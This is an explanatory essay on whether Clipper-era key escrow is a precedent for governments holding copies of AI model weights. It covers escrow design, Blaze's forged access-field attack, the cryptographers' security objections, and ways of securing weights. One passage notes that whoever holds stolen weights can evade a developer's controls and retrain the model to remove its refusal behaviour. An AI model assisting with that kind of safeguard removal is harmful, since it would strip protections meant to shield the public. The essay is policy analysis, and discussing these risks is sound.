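# Key escrow and exceptional access as a precedent for government copies of AI model weights

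## Encryption keys, model weights and government copies

Key escrow means keeping a copy of an encryption key with a third party, so that a government with legal authority can decrypt whatever the key protects. The United States government proposed it in April 1993 with the Clipper chip, a microchip for encrypted telephones. Officials in several countries have since asked for other built-in ways to read encrypted communications. Cryptographers have mostly answered that building in government access weakens security for everyone.

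A similar dispute may now be forming around artificial intelligence. An advanced AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights. Many companies keep this file secret, and anyone who obtains it can copy it. Governments already use these models, and the United States runs at least one on its own supercomputer. Encryption keys and model weights differ, and "government access" to a model can mean several arrangements, so key escrow may be a less direct precedent for government copies of weights than it seems.

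### A phone call and its key

Suppose Anna phones Ben. Anyone who taps the line can listen. If both have encrypting phones, however, Anna's phone turns her voice into a stream of numbers and scrambles it by a fixed procedure, called a cipher. Millions of phones may use the same cipher, but the scrambling also depends on a key, a secret number that both phones have. Ben's phone uses the key to run the procedure backwards. An eavesdropper records only noise, and even if he knows the cipher, he can do little except try one key after another. The Clipper chip's key was 80 bits long, according to the National Research Council's study of American encryption policy, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). That allows about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible keys, though each takes up only ten bytes, the space of a ten-letter word.

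Phones of this kind normally encrypt each call with a new number, called the session key. Someone who steals the key for one call can decrypt only that call. If both phones also delete the key when Anna and Ben hang up, a thief who later gets into either phone won't find it, so recordings of the call stay unreadable. Engineers call this forward secrecy. In *Keys under doormats*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) counted it among the practices then making the Internet safer.

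If a government office holds a copy of the key, Anna and Ben notice no difference, and the eavesdropper still hears noise. But if the office also has a recording of the line, it can decrypt the call as Ben's phone does and hear both sides. It can't do this with the key alone.

The Clipper design avoided the need to hand the government a separate session key for every call, which would have been cumbersome. Each chip had its own permanent key, and the government would keep a copy. With every call, the phone sent the session key in an encrypted form that the permanent key could decrypt. Anyone who had the permanent key could decrypt every call to or from the phone for as long as it was in use, so a single theft could expose far more than one call.

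The National Research Council noted that an escrowed cipher need not be weak. It described the schemes it examined as offering strong protection against outsiders and none against people with authorised access. That was the intention, but the cipher works the same way for anyone who has the key, so it keeps out unauthorised listeners only while the escrowed copy of the key is secure.

### "Exceptional access" and "escrow"

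The access governments have asked for is usually called "exceptional access", a phrase that goes back to the Council's study. Its third chapter, *Needs for Access to Encrypted Information*, introduces the phrase on page 80 for situations in which an authorised party needs, and can obtain, the readable form of encrypted data. Such access is exceptional in contrast to the routine access Anna and Ben have to a call they meant for each other, because a third person's listening to it is "an unusual subsequent event".

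In 1996 the Council applied the term "exceptional access" to investigators with a court order, but also to an employer who needs a file that an absent employee has encrypted, and to a user who has forgotten the key to his own archive. Abelson and colleagues cited the same page when they took up the term in 2015, but they were writing about the demands of law enforcement. This section uses the term in that narrower sense, to mean any built-in way for a government to read encrypted data that users meant to keep private.

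"Escrow" is a worse word because it suggests a service to the depositor. In ordinary escrow, as the Council described it, someone gives money or a deed to an independent agent, who holds it under rules set by the parties to the deal and releases it when the conditions are met. The agent has no stake in the outcome and is liable for mistakes.

Very little of this was true of Clipper, where the deposit served the government rather than the key's owner. The buyer of a telephone deposited nothing. The factory put the key into the chip, and copies of its two halves were to go to offices within the Departments of Commerce and the Treasury. The owner could read the rules for releasing the key but could not change them, and the offices would release it without his knowledge, though wiretap law would normally let him find out afterwards.

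Some deposits do serve the owner, which adds to the confusion. A company may keep spare keys so it can still open its archive after an employee leaves. *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (1998), an earlier report by many of the same cryptographers, distinguished this kind of backup from covert police access to telephone calls, and argued that a system's costs and risks depend heavily on which of these it has to provide. Anyone who talks about putting model weights "in escrow" with a government ought to say whom the deposit is for.

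### Model weights

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. Computers set these numbers during training by adjusting them gradually until the model does better on a huge body of examples. The research organisation RAND describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the publication of weights, describes them as what the model has learned. To answer a question, a computer turns it into numbers, does a great deal of arithmetic on them using the weights, and turns the result back into words.

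A copy of a model's weights contains the same numbers as the original file, so running it gives a model of the same ability. Some developers publish their weights, which lets others run the same models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes a market for Chinese models released in this way, in which any company with servers, from Amazon and Microsoft to specialist firms, can run them and sell the service, and competition pushes the price towards the bare cost of computing.

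Running the weights does require servers, though. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of a published model called Kimi K3, recommends running it on sixty-four or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on countries that depend on foreign AI, cites this figure and concludes that possessing weights is necessary but not sufficient. Holding weights without the servers is something like holding Anna's key without a recording of the line. A thief with a laptop would get little out of a model of that size, but a foreign intelligence service probably has the machines or can rent them.

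A company that sells access to a model keeps the weights secret partly because a rival with the file could sell the same thing and push down the price. Secrecy also lets the company control how the model is used. As long as the model runs only on the developer's machines, the developer can check who is using it, keep a record, limit the number of requests and cut a customer off. Someone with the file can avoid these controls and can also train the model further to try to remove whatever training makes it refuse dangerous requests.

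Security specialists treat theft by foreign states as a serious prospect. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than twenty leaders from industry, government and civil society. These leaders ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first in importance, and tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights eighth. Several of the authors disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security, so the exact ranking should be treated with some caution.

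The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for very strict protection, would keep every system that touches the weights on an isolated network inside a single building and cap how much data can leave over network connections. Anything larger would have to travel on encrypted physical media under guard. Such a cap makes sense for model weights because the file is so large, but it would not protect a ten-byte key, which a person could read out over the telephone.

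### Sealed copies, working copies and hosted access

A state copy is a copy of a model's weights held on a government's own systems or by a custodian for the government. A government can also use a model without having a copy.

A working copy is one that the government decrypts and runs on its own computers. In August 2025, for example, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its supercomputer Venado, by then on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model for researchers at the American nuclear weapons laboratories, who used it on problems such as the ageing of plutonium. OpenAI had earlier said in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to install a model on Venado. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*,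 an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and carried the weights in locked metal briefcases. Los Alamos did not explain in its announcement how much access its own staff have to the file, and this may well differ between working copies.

One argument for government copies of model weights is independence from the vendor. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that a government needs weights that no vendor can withdraw and that the government can adapt on classified data without a vendor's involvement.

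With hosted access, the government uses or tests the model but never receives the weights, which stay on the systems of the developer or its cloud partner. Sandia National Laboratories, another of the weapons laboratories, did this for everyday office work. According to Sandia's *SandiaAI chat*, the laboratory set up its own separate instance of ChatGPT in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, where employees can ask sensitive but unclassified questions. Sandia controls its instance, but the weights remain with the companies.

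What matters is who holds the weights, and a model's use on a classified network is a poor guide to that. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, report that by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. A company could hand over the weights under such an agreement, or it could run the model itself in a facility cleared for secret work.

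A sealed copy is a government copy that stays encrypted and that nobody runs. No government appears to have announced one, but a law could, for example, require each developer to leave its latest weights on an encrypted drive in a government vault. A court would keep the key, without which the weights are unreadable, and could release it only if the developer collapsed or saboteurs destroyed the developer's own copies.

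*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the closest published proposal, called model locking. Chips would encrypt the weights during training, and the model would be unusable outside approved settings unless an oversight body granted a key. The oversight body controls the key and need not hold the weights file, whereas in the invented example the government holds the file and a court holds the key. In both schemes, protecting the model depends largely on protecting a key, which was already a problem for key escrow.

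### Does a copy for one government become a copy for its enemies?

The central claim of the encryption debate, as Abelson and colleagues put it, is that if law enforcement's keys opened everything, an attacker who got hold of those keys "would enjoy the same privilege". A government that secures access for itself therefore risks giving it to its enemies. Does a government copy of model weights carry the same risk?

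The privacy argument against key escrow does not directly apply to model weights, because a government that holds the weights can run the model but cannot thereby read what the developer's other customers type into it. The argument about theft still applies, though its strength may depend on the arrangement. A foreign intelligence service that copied the weights from a machine like Venado could run the model itself, given enough computers, without intercepting anything further. If it stole the drive from the imagined vault, it would also have to steal the key, perhaps from a different institution. Hosted access creates no second copy to steal and leaves the developer's own copy as exposed to theft as before. An intruder who took over a Sandia employee's account could query the model until someone noticed and closed the account.

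## How the Clipper chip worked and why it failed

The Clipper programme got far enough to provide a real example for judging the danger that spies might steal escrowed keys. A private company, Mykotronx, programmed the first chips while government officers watched, and the officers locked copies of the split keys in safes. The policy had failed within about five years, though theft seems to have had little to do with it.

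The Clipper programme began in response to the TSD-3600, which AT&T announced in 1992. The device fitted between the handset and base of an ordinary phone and encrypted calls with DES, the government's published standard cipher. Matt Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that officials worried about criminals buying it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed a replacement chip with a built-in way to wiretap calls. AT&T agreed to use the new chip and recalled the DES model, and the government agreed to buy a significant number of the phones.

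### The access field

Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, encrypted data in 64-bit blocks using an 80-bit session key. DES keys were 56 bits long, so trying every Skipjack key would take about 17 million (2²⁴) times as many attempts.

The Clipper chip's cipher, Skipjack, was secret, unlike DES. *Key Escrowing Today*, by Dorothy Denning, who had reviewed the cipher for the government, and Miles Smid, who managed the escrow programme, explains why. Anyone who knew the cipher could have built it into a product without the escrow, giving users the government's strong encryption with no way in for the police. The secrecy was therefore there to protect wiretapping rather than callers, and it depended on nobody taking the chip apart. *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), the notice in which NIST, the federal standards agency, adopted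 the design, gives an estimate that a specialised laboratory would need one to four years and $1 million to $4 million to reverse-engineer the chip.

Suppose Anna and Ben both have Clipper phones. When Anna calls, the two phones agree on a session key by exchanging numbers from which an eavesdropper cannot work it out, and each phone passes the key to its chip. Anna's chip then makes a 128-bit block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field:

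1. It encrypts the session key with its own permanent key, the unit key. The result is 80 bits long.
2. It adds the chip's 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number computed from the session key and other data so that the receiving chip can detect a damaged or altered field.
3. It encrypts all 128 bits with the family key, which all compatible chips share.

Anna's phone sends the field before the conversation starts, and Ben's chip won't decrypt anything until it has received a field with a correct checksum. The field is meant for a wiretapper. Ben's phone has no other use for it, because it already has the session key and couldn't extract that key from the field without Anna's unit key.

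An investigator with a court order records the call, including the field. A special PC, loaded with the family key, removes the field's outer layer of encryption and displays the serial number of Anna's chip. The investigator sends this number to the two agencies that hold the escrowed keys, NIST and a division of the Treasury, and certifies that the wiretap is lawful. A government attorney must confirm this. Each agency then supplies its part of the unit key. The PC combines the parts, uses the unit key to decrypt the session key, and uses the session key to decrypt the call.

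Both directions of a call use the same session key, so investigators who have the unit key of Anna's chip can also hear Ben. NIST wrote this into the standard after one commenter asked for access to both sides of a conversation. Under the 1994 procedures, officers would carry the key parts to investigators on floppy disks. The designers of a planned automated system wanted investigators to be able to decrypt calls within two hours of a valid request.

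### Splitting the unit key

Each agency held a "key component", a number as long as the unit key itself. The operation that joins the two components is called exclusive-or. It compares two bits and gives 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. With 8 bits instead of 80, it might go like this:

```
NIST's component        0110 1011
Treasury's component    1101 1001
Unit key                1011 0010
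```

In the first position, NIST has 0 and the Treasury has 1. The bits differ, so the key begins with 1. In the second position, both have 1, so the second bit of the key is 0.

A thief who has only NIST's component learns nothing about the key. Each bit of the Treasury's component is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so to the thief, each bit of the key is too. Giving each agency half of the key would have been much weaker, because a thief with 40 of the 80 bits would have only 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, combinations left to try.

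Denning and Smid describe how the key components were protected. The chips were programmed in a room with the strongest physical security the government used. Officers from both agencies had to be present, and if one stepped out, everyone had to leave. A workstation generated each unit key and its components, encrypted the components and wrote them to floppy disks. The officers carried the disks back in tamper-detecting packages and stored them in safes that took two people to open. NIST put the cost of the escrow system at about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

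Splitting each unit key protected it in storage, but the whole key existed in the workstation that created it and would exist again in the investigators' PC during a wiretap. The officers erased the key data from the workstation after each session, and investigators had to erase the unit key by the time the wiretap expired. An industry organisation told NIST that a technical change could stop a leaked unit key from exposing all of a device's calls. NIST replied that procedures for controlling the key lay outside the standard, and that designers could add technical limits to later chips. Splitting the key also offered little protection against an order from higher in the executive branch, since both agencies belonged to it.

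### A useless field that passes the check

In 1994 Blaze was a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, and the NSA gave him sample cards for encrypting e-mail and files on a PC. The cards contained Capstone, a more advanced chip with the same access field as Clipper. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), Blaze asked what forced a user to send a genuine access field.

The card rejected both a field left over from an earlier session key and a valid field with a single bit changed. But the receiving chip doesn't have the sender's unit key, so it can't check whether the 80 encrypted bits contain the session key. It can only remove the outer layer of encryption and verify the checksum. A 16-bit checksum has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible values, so about one in 65,536 random 128-bit strings will pass by chance.

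Anna can therefore have her computer generate random strings and try each on her own card until the card accepts one. If she sends that string with an encrypted e-mail, Ben's card will accept it too. A wiretapper who removes the outer layer finds a random serial number and 80 random bits where the encrypted session key should be.

Each trial took about 38 milliseconds on Blaze's equipment, and a search needs 65,536 trials on average, so an average search takes about 42 minutes. The draft that Blaze circulated in May 1994 gave 28 minutes. His colleague Steve Bellovin (1994), in *Matt Blaze's Clipper attack*, also reached 28 minutes by assuming half as many trials at 50 milliseconds each, and the draft's figure may rest on the same assumptions. The higher number of trials is the right average for random guessing, because Anna learns nothing about the next string from one that fails.

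Forty-two minutes is far too long to wait for a phone call to connect. Denning and Smid add that AT&T's phone had no external connection for testing fields, and that it timed out if a valid field did not arrive quickly. But the delay is acceptable for e-mail and stored files. Blaze built a file-encryption program that used forged fields and, apart from the delay, worked like one that used valid fields. He calculated that sixty cards working in parallel would cut the search to under 45 seconds.

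The obvious fix was a longer checksum. With 32 bits, the same search on one card would take about five years. But the 128-bit field was already full, and enlarging it probably meant re-engineering the chips and the products around them. Denning and Smid expected production cards to count faulty fields and pause or lock up after too many. Blaze thought such a counter would be hard to build reliably, and he pointed out that an enemy could use it to disable someone's card by sending it noise.

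Two people who both wanted to avoid the escrow could do so more easily by encrypting their messages with a second cipher, or by having the receiving card generate a field for itself so that the sender never transmitted one. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* says that anyone trying to evade a wiretap would most likely choose something simpler than Blaze's search, and that government researchers had already accepted that a determined user could defeat the access feature. The forged field was still a more serious problem for the government, because it worked even when the other person had ordinary equipment and was not trying to evade anything.

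Blaze had found a way for users to evade the escrow. As he and NIST both pointed out, his methods did not let an outsider read anyone's messages or give access to the escrowed keys. A forged field also protects Anna from a thief who has stolen her unit key, because it contains no session key for the thief to decrypt. With model weights, the nearest equivalent would be a developer who deposits a useless file with the government.

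Blaze's 2011 history mentions no theft of the escrowed keys. Neither does *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Craig Jarvis and Martin's study from Royal Holloway, University of London, of why the policy ended. Denning and Smid reported that, as of September 1994, the agencies had not released any operational key components even to investigators. None of this shows that the safes were secure. The chips never spread widely among the public, so the keys were a less valuable target than the designers had planned for, and a foreign intelligence service that had copied them would have kept quiet. Clipper is therefore weak evidence, for either side, about how well a government can guard a valuable secret.

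### Why the government gave up

When NIST asked for comments on the proposed standard in 1993, it received 298 from companies and individuals, nearly all hostile. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had collected and forwarded 225 of them, so the comments are a poor sample of public opinion, but they raised many of the objections that mattered later. Fifteen industry organisations and 193 individuals objected to the secret cipher. NIST answered that independent experts had examined it and that the escrow could not work without the secrecy. Two hundred individuals wanted a guarantee that the voluntary standard was not a first step towards banning other encryption, and NIST replied that the administration would propose no law limiting its use. A smaller group doubted that criminals would use a phone the police could tap. NIST answered that the administration wanted to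 make such phones common and affordable, which did not really address that doubt.

Clipper was voluntary, so its success depended on people choosing to buy it. AT&T's TSD-3600 was the only full product that any company made with the chip, and it cost over $1,000. By the 1990s, as Blaze points out, software could often encrypt communications at almost no extra cost, whereas Clipper required special hardware. Replacing that hardware with software was hard because users could alter the software to remove the escrow, and NIST acknowledged that secure software versions had been difficult to devise.

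The government relied mainly on export controls to promote escrow. American law treated encryption as a munition, and a company needed a licence to sell it abroad. Many manufacturers sold only a weak version rather than make a separate strong one for Americans. Escrow offered them a way to sell stronger encryption in both markets, because the government would let them export escrowed products. But foreign customers had other suppliers. Jarvis and Martin cite a June 1993 count by an American software trade association, which found 143 foreign encryption products on the market and 133 American ones.

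In July 1996 the administration formally announced a modified policy called "key recovery", under which trusted private companies would hold the keys. That October it offered to let companies export products with 56-bit keys, up from 40 bits, for two years if they committed to building key recovery into later products. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to develop the idea, and more than fifty eventually belonged. It is unclear how many of them sincerely supported it. Jim Bidzos, head of the encryption company RSA, which was a member of the alliance, wrote in the *New York Times* a year later that key recovery was more like giving the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives.

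Most other governments declined to follow. France sided with the United States, but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland objected on civil-liberties grounds, and Britain's new Labour government withdrew its predecessor's support. In May 1997 the OECD, then a group of 29 mostly rich countries, issued a policy paper that did not back escrow. The European Commission rejected escrow outright in October, arguing that people who feared monitoring might prefer to stay offline.

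Members of Congress introduced some bills to promote escrow and others to free encryption from controls, but none became law. Federal judges disagreed over whether the export rules violated freedom of speech. By the end of the decade, the government had relaxed those rules and given up on escrow. The NSA published Skipjack in 1998. NIST did not withdraw its *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) until October 2015.

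Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people from government, industry, academia and privacy groups in early 2021, and examined documents from the Clipper period, to find out which of these pressures mattered most. They conclude that industry's claim that it would lose foreign markets because of escrow was decisive. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the Clinton administration's committee on encryption, called industry the strongest voice and the biggest factor. He also recalled that policy briefings never treated the court cases as significant. The interviewees gave the stalemate in Congress little weight.

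The conclusion is plausible, but it rests partly on memories more than twenty years old, and some of the interviewees had lobbied against escrow themselves. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed. He credited the court rulings and public anger about privacy, and saw little influence from industry. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel when the government announced Clipper, thought nobody had examined industry's claim very closely. He suggested that a company could perhaps have sold escrowed products in Turkey and kept the keys there under Turkish law.

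Blaze's account fits most of this. He thinks his 1994 paper may have hastened Clipper's end, but that escrow would probably have failed even with a sounder design. None of Jarvis and Martin's interviewees called the paper decisive, and the policy lasted about three years after it appeared. The accounts differ more over security. Blaze puts the growing database of keys first among the problems that made escrow unworkable, because eavesdroppers would want to break into it. Jarvis and Martin think technical criticism had at most a minor effect on the decision, since officials may have been willing to accept some added risk in return for access. Blaze may still be right about the database, because he was explaining why escrow was a bad system, while Jarvis and Martin were explaining why the White House stopped pushing it.

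The objection that seems to have mattered most was commercial. Foreign customers would not want a phone or program that let the American government read their messages, and they worried more about that government than about someone stealing the keys. They would have less reason to object to the government holding a copy of a model's weights, because the copy would not expose anyone's messages.

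## The cryptographers' case against government access

If Jarvis and Martin are right, the White House worried more about lost exports than about weak security. But experts kept making the security argument after Clipper. Eleven cryptographers and computer scientists set it out in a report in May 1997, after the Clinton administration had moved on to key recovery. A year later they revised the report, *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, & Trusted Third Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998), and answered their critics in a new preface. All eleven, with four others, signed *Keys under doormats* in 2015, when the director of the FBI and the British prime minister were again asking for access.

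### What governments were asking for

The cryptographers started from what governments wanted any design to do, rather than from faults in particular designs. Governments wanted police to get readable data without the user's knowledge, at any hour and usually within two hours of asking. This access was to cover phone calls and e-mail as well as stored files, and nearly every encryption product in every country was to provide it. The American export rule published that December (Federal Register, 1996) refers to "a worldwide key management infrastructure".

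Abelson and colleagues argued in 1998 that any key escrow system has two features. It provides a way to get the data outside the normal process of encryption and decryption, and it depends on one or more secret keys that someone has to protect for a long time. Their objections follow from these features, so they apply whether a government or a company holds the keys.

William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, complained that the cryptographers had set up "a lot of straw men". He said the government had no plan for a single massive system and expected businesses to run several smaller ones, according to Nextgov's *Experts pan administration's key-recovery infrastructure* (1997). The cryptographers replied that the risks came mainly from what the systems had to do, however many there were. That seems mostly right, since a small recovery centre would also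 have to keep live keys and answer police requests quickly. But dividing customers among many centres would limit what a thief could get from any one.

### The argument

Drawing on both reports, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. To guarantee access, a system needs a route to the readable data that bypasses the user, and someone has to keep a secret that opens it.
2. The people who keep the secret, or who may ask for its use, can abuse it.
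3. The secret opens many users' data at once, so thieves will spend far more to get it than they would spend on one user's key.
4. The secret has to last for as long as the police may want to look back, so users can no longer protect old messages by deleting keys.
5. The police want quick answers, so the keyholders can't use the slowest and safest ways of guarding the secret.
6. The police gain little unless nearly all encryption products provide access, and a system that large and complicated will contain mistakes that nobody finds in time.
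7. Building and running the system costs a great deal, and users pay for it even where it helps neither them nor the police.
8. Other governments will demand the same access, and nobody has an agreed way to decide which of them should have it.

The cryptographers concluded that government access on this scale would make everyone's data substantially less safe, and that nobody knew how to build it securely.

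Most of this was already in the 1997 report. In 2015 Abelson and colleagues regrouped it under three headings: the reversal of good security practice, added complexity and concentrated targets. They also gave much more weight to the problem of other governments.

### A year of messages and one stolen key

Suppose Anna and Ben send each other 40 encrypted messages a day, each with its own session key. A thief records all 14,600 messages they send in a year but can't read any of them. On the last day of the year, he steals a key.

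What the thief can read depends on how the phones handle session keys. In an older method, Ben has a public key, which anyone may know and which only encrypts, and a private key, which decrypts and which he keeps to himself. Anna's phone generates a session key, encrypts it with Ben's public key and sends it with the message. If the thief steals Ben's private key, he can recover every session key Anna sent this way and read the 7,300 messages she wrote, assuming she and Ben each wrote half.

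With forward secrecy, the two phones agree on a fresh session key each time and delete it after use. They use their long-term keys only to prove their identities. A thief who breaks into Ben's phone may find old messages that Ben has kept in readable form, but nothing that decrypts the recordings. He can read new messages as long as he stays in the phone and intercepts each exchange. If Ben discovers him after three days, that comes to about 120 messages.

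With escrow, Anna's phone also encrypts a copy of each session key with an escrow agent's public key and attaches it to the message. The phones can still delete their own copies, but the thief has already recorded the encrypted copies attached to the messages. If he steals the agent's private key, he can read all 14,600 messages without touching either phone. He can also read any messages he has recorded from the agent's other customers. When the agent discovers the theft and changes its key, later messages are safe, but the year's recordings remain permanently readable.

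The agent could reduce the loss by changing its key every month and destroying old keys once the police no longer need them. A thief who stole one key could then decrypt only one month of data. But the agent has to keep keys for as far back as the police want to search. If that is a year, a thief who copies all twelve keys can decrypt the whole year. In 2015 Abelson and colleagues wrote that every known method of third-party escrow was incompatible with forward secrecy, which companies were then adopting quickly.

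An agent could also keep a separate key for each user. In 1998 the cryptographers accepted that this would make any one theft less serious, but the agent would have to create and distribute many more keys, with more opportunities for error. A single key for everyone is much simpler, and an engineer might be able to prove such a system secure, assuming nobody steals the key. Several commercial products of the time used almost exactly this single-key design.

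### Why a reader can also forge

Modern encryption often uses the session key both to scramble a message and to verify who sent it and that nobody altered it, a method called authenticated encryption. Anna's phone scrambles the message with the key and also uses the key to compute a short check value, which it attaches. Ben's phone recomputes the value from what it received. If someone changed even one character on the way, the values won't match and the phone rejects the message. If they match, the writer must have had the key. Only Anna and Ben have it, and Ben knows he didn't write the message, so Anna did.

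An escrow agent who can recover the key could also use it to forge messages. Suppose Anna sends Ben an instruction to sell some shares at 40 dollars. Someone who has the key and controls the connection could change the price to 14 and compute a new check value, and Ben's phone would accept the result as Anna's. The forger would have to do this while the phones were still using that key, so an agent that releases keys days later is less of a danger. But agencies that want to listen to conversations live need the key while a forger could still use it.

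Engineers could go back to using separate keys for encrypting and authenticating messages, and escrow only the encryption key. Abelson and colleagues objected in 2015 that this would double the computation and create many opportunities for mistakes.

The cryptographers had met a similar difficulty in the 1990s with signing keys, which people use to sign contracts and payments electronically. An owner who loses a signing key can cancel it and get another, so owners don't need an escrowed copy, and neither do the police. But some keys both sign and encrypt, and escrowing those lets the escrow agent, or anyone who steals the copy, sign in the owner's name. Leaving signing keys out of escrow creates a problem for the police, because two people who trust each other's signing keys can use them to agree on an encryption key that no agent has.

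### Insiders, and the NSA's view of them

Key escrow requires trusting the staff who run the system. In 1998 Abelson and colleagues named ideology, greed and blackmail as reasons someone might betray that trust. They also worried that institutions might abuse their access. For example, a country's police might use it to help domestic companies against foreign rivals.

An analyst at the NSA, which had designed Clipper, described much the same danger in *Threat and Vulnerability Model for Key Recovery* (1998). According to Nextgov's *NSA report details risks of key-recovery technology* (1998), a committee of officials and outsiders had asked for the paper while drafting a standard for federal agencies. The public copy is a scan by a trade newspaper, *Federal Computer Week*, with a note that it is not an official NSA document, but the agency commented on the paper's contents and did not disown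 it.

The analyst rated each possible attacker by resources, access to the system and willingness to take risks. Foreign spies and organised criminals had plenty of resources and would take risks, but they had little access. An employee of the recovery centre had little money and was reluctant to take risks, but had so much access that the analyst called the rogue employee "the most formidable threat". Such a person was more likely to sell that access to criminals or foreign spies than to use it alone, so the analyst wrote that the centre's staff had to be highly trustworthy. The centre was also an attractive target, since a thief who got in could take every user's keys.

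An easier method for a dishonest police officer was to add an extra name to a genuine request, or to persuade the centre that he had a court order when he had none. The analyst advised dividing the service between two independent agents.

Dave Banisar, a lawyer at the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center, took the paper as an admission that key recovery had serious problems. But the NSA told the newspaper that "there would be minimal risk" if designers took appropriate countermeasures against each of the listed threats. Peter Neumann, one of the eleven cryptographers, answered that disconnecting every key-recovery system from the rest of the world would reduce the risk, but that any government access would connect them again to insecure computers and networks. The two sides largely agreed about who might attack, but disagreed about whether anyone could carry out all the countermeasures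 in a system the police used every day.

### Speed against safety

Security engineers can protect a very valuable key well by keeping it off all networks, for instance in a bank's safe deposit box, or by dividing it among several people who have to act together. Retrieving a key protected in these ways takes time, and governments wanted keys quickly. American export rules gave a recovery agent two hours to answer a request, day or night, and a 1997 British proposal allowed only one hour.

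Abelson and colleagues listed what the agent's staff would have to do in that time for a single key. They would have to:

- confirm that the request came from a real officer, who might belong to any of more than 17,000 American police agencies;
- check the court order, the person it named and the dates it covered;
- recover the key and put it in the right format;
- send it securely to the officer and to nobody else;
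- record what they had done.

Staff at a distant recovery centre might not have time to investigate a request that looked wrong. A company's own staff have an easier job, because the supervisor who releases a spare key usually knows the employee asking for it. The centre would have to rely on documents, which people can forge, or on electronic signatures. Someone who stole an officer's signing key could send the centre convincing requests for many other keys.

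In 2015 Abelson and colleagues wrote that the demand for rapid access made it impractical to store keys offline or to split them. This is hard to dispute for offline storage but less clear for split keys, because the government split Clipper's keys and still planned an automated system that would meet a two-hour target. In the more careful 1998 version of the argument, splitting a key would at least double the agents' costs, each agent would need a fast system for releasing its part, and an attacker could wait where the police put the parts together. On that account, rapid access removes some of the protection that splitting gives, but not all of it.

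Some governments have since relaxed their deadlines. The US Department of Commerce removed its requirements for recovery agents from the export rules in December 1998. In 2018, a British minister told Parliament that companies must be able to carry out warrants "securely and quickly" (Hansard, 2018). For intercepted communications, the British regulations allowed one working day, or longer if the government agreed. A day is enough time to telephone the court and perhaps to fetch a disk from a safe, but in 1998 the cryptographers had doubted that even a one-day limit would make a worldwide system manageable.

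### Size and cost

More than 800 encryption products already existed when the cryptographers wrote, and they expected about 100 million Internet users by 2000. A full escrow system might have to cover hundreds of billions of session keys, held by thousands of agents in many countries. Nobody had run a secure system anywhere near that size, and the cryptographers wrote that "we simply do not know how to build" one.

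By 2015 the cryptographers were more concerned about software. Hundreds of thousands of developers would have to add an access feature to their products and test it, and testing would be harder because the police would use the feature secretly. Security software was already going wrong without such a feature. About two-thirds of websites used a program called OpenSSL to encrypt their connections, and one missing check in its code left 17% of all websites open to data theft for two years. A flaw in a well-known protocol published in 1978 went unnoticed until 1995.

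These examples show that security software is hard to get right, but they provide little evidence of how much worse government access would make it. Two other kinds of evidence are more direct. In the 1990s, American export rules forced companies to build weak encryption into some products. Websites kept supporting it for customers with old software, so attackers could still exploit it two decades later. Abelson and colleagues also cited cases in Greece and Italy where people had misused wiretapping systems built for the police.

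In 1998 the cryptographers gave only a vague cost estimate for a worldwide system, "potentially many billions of dollars", and acknowledged that nobody had worked out the economics. They compared this with encryption that cost its users almost nothing. Escrow would need centres staffed around the clock by trusted people, and officials to test the products and inspect the centres. Users would also have a continuing burden, because a recovery agent might go bankrupt or be sold to a customer's competitor years after the customer had last used it, and could still decrypt that customer's files.

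### Which governments get a key?

Abelson and colleagues wrote in 2015 that "the greatest impediment to exceptional access may be jurisdiction". If someone in the United States messages someone in China through a British company's app, all three governments may have laws that require access.

The app could encrypt a copy of every session key for each government's police. Anna's messages would be only as safe as the key held by the least careful of the three police forces, and the Chinese authorities could read them whenever they liked. If the company refused China, it might have to leave the Chinese market. A single escrow agent trusted by both Washington and Beijing would avoid some of these problems, but it is hard to think of one.

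A rule that applied only inside one country would be simpler, but criminals could get their software from abroad. An app could use the user's location to choose which government gets access, but users can fake their location. Phone makers could install an FBI key in every phone sold in America, but visitors, who are often the people terrorism investigators care about, would bring phones without one. If border guards installed keys in visitors' phones, American travellers would have to hand their phones to guards in other countries, who might install something worse.

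Which governments should get access is the least technical question in the cryptographers' case. The cryptographers said that answering such questions took more than technical expertise, so their authority counts for less here than on forward secrecy. Better engineering would not help much either, because even if the FBI could guard its keys perfectly, somebody would still have to decide whether the Chinese police should have keys too.

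### What the cryptographers did not claim

The cryptographers did not object to small key-recovery systems. In 1998 they wrote that it is "not difficult" to build one that recovers keys under some agreed policy, and that many organisations already did so. By 2015 companies commonly kept spare keys for their employees' laptops. Police who suspected a trader at a London bank of fraud could serve a notice on the bank's chief executive and get the trader's laptop decrypted. Abelson and colleagues thought this worked "tolerably well" within a company, or within a well-regulated industry in one jurisdiction. It could still fail if the trader had used other software or said he had forgotten his password.

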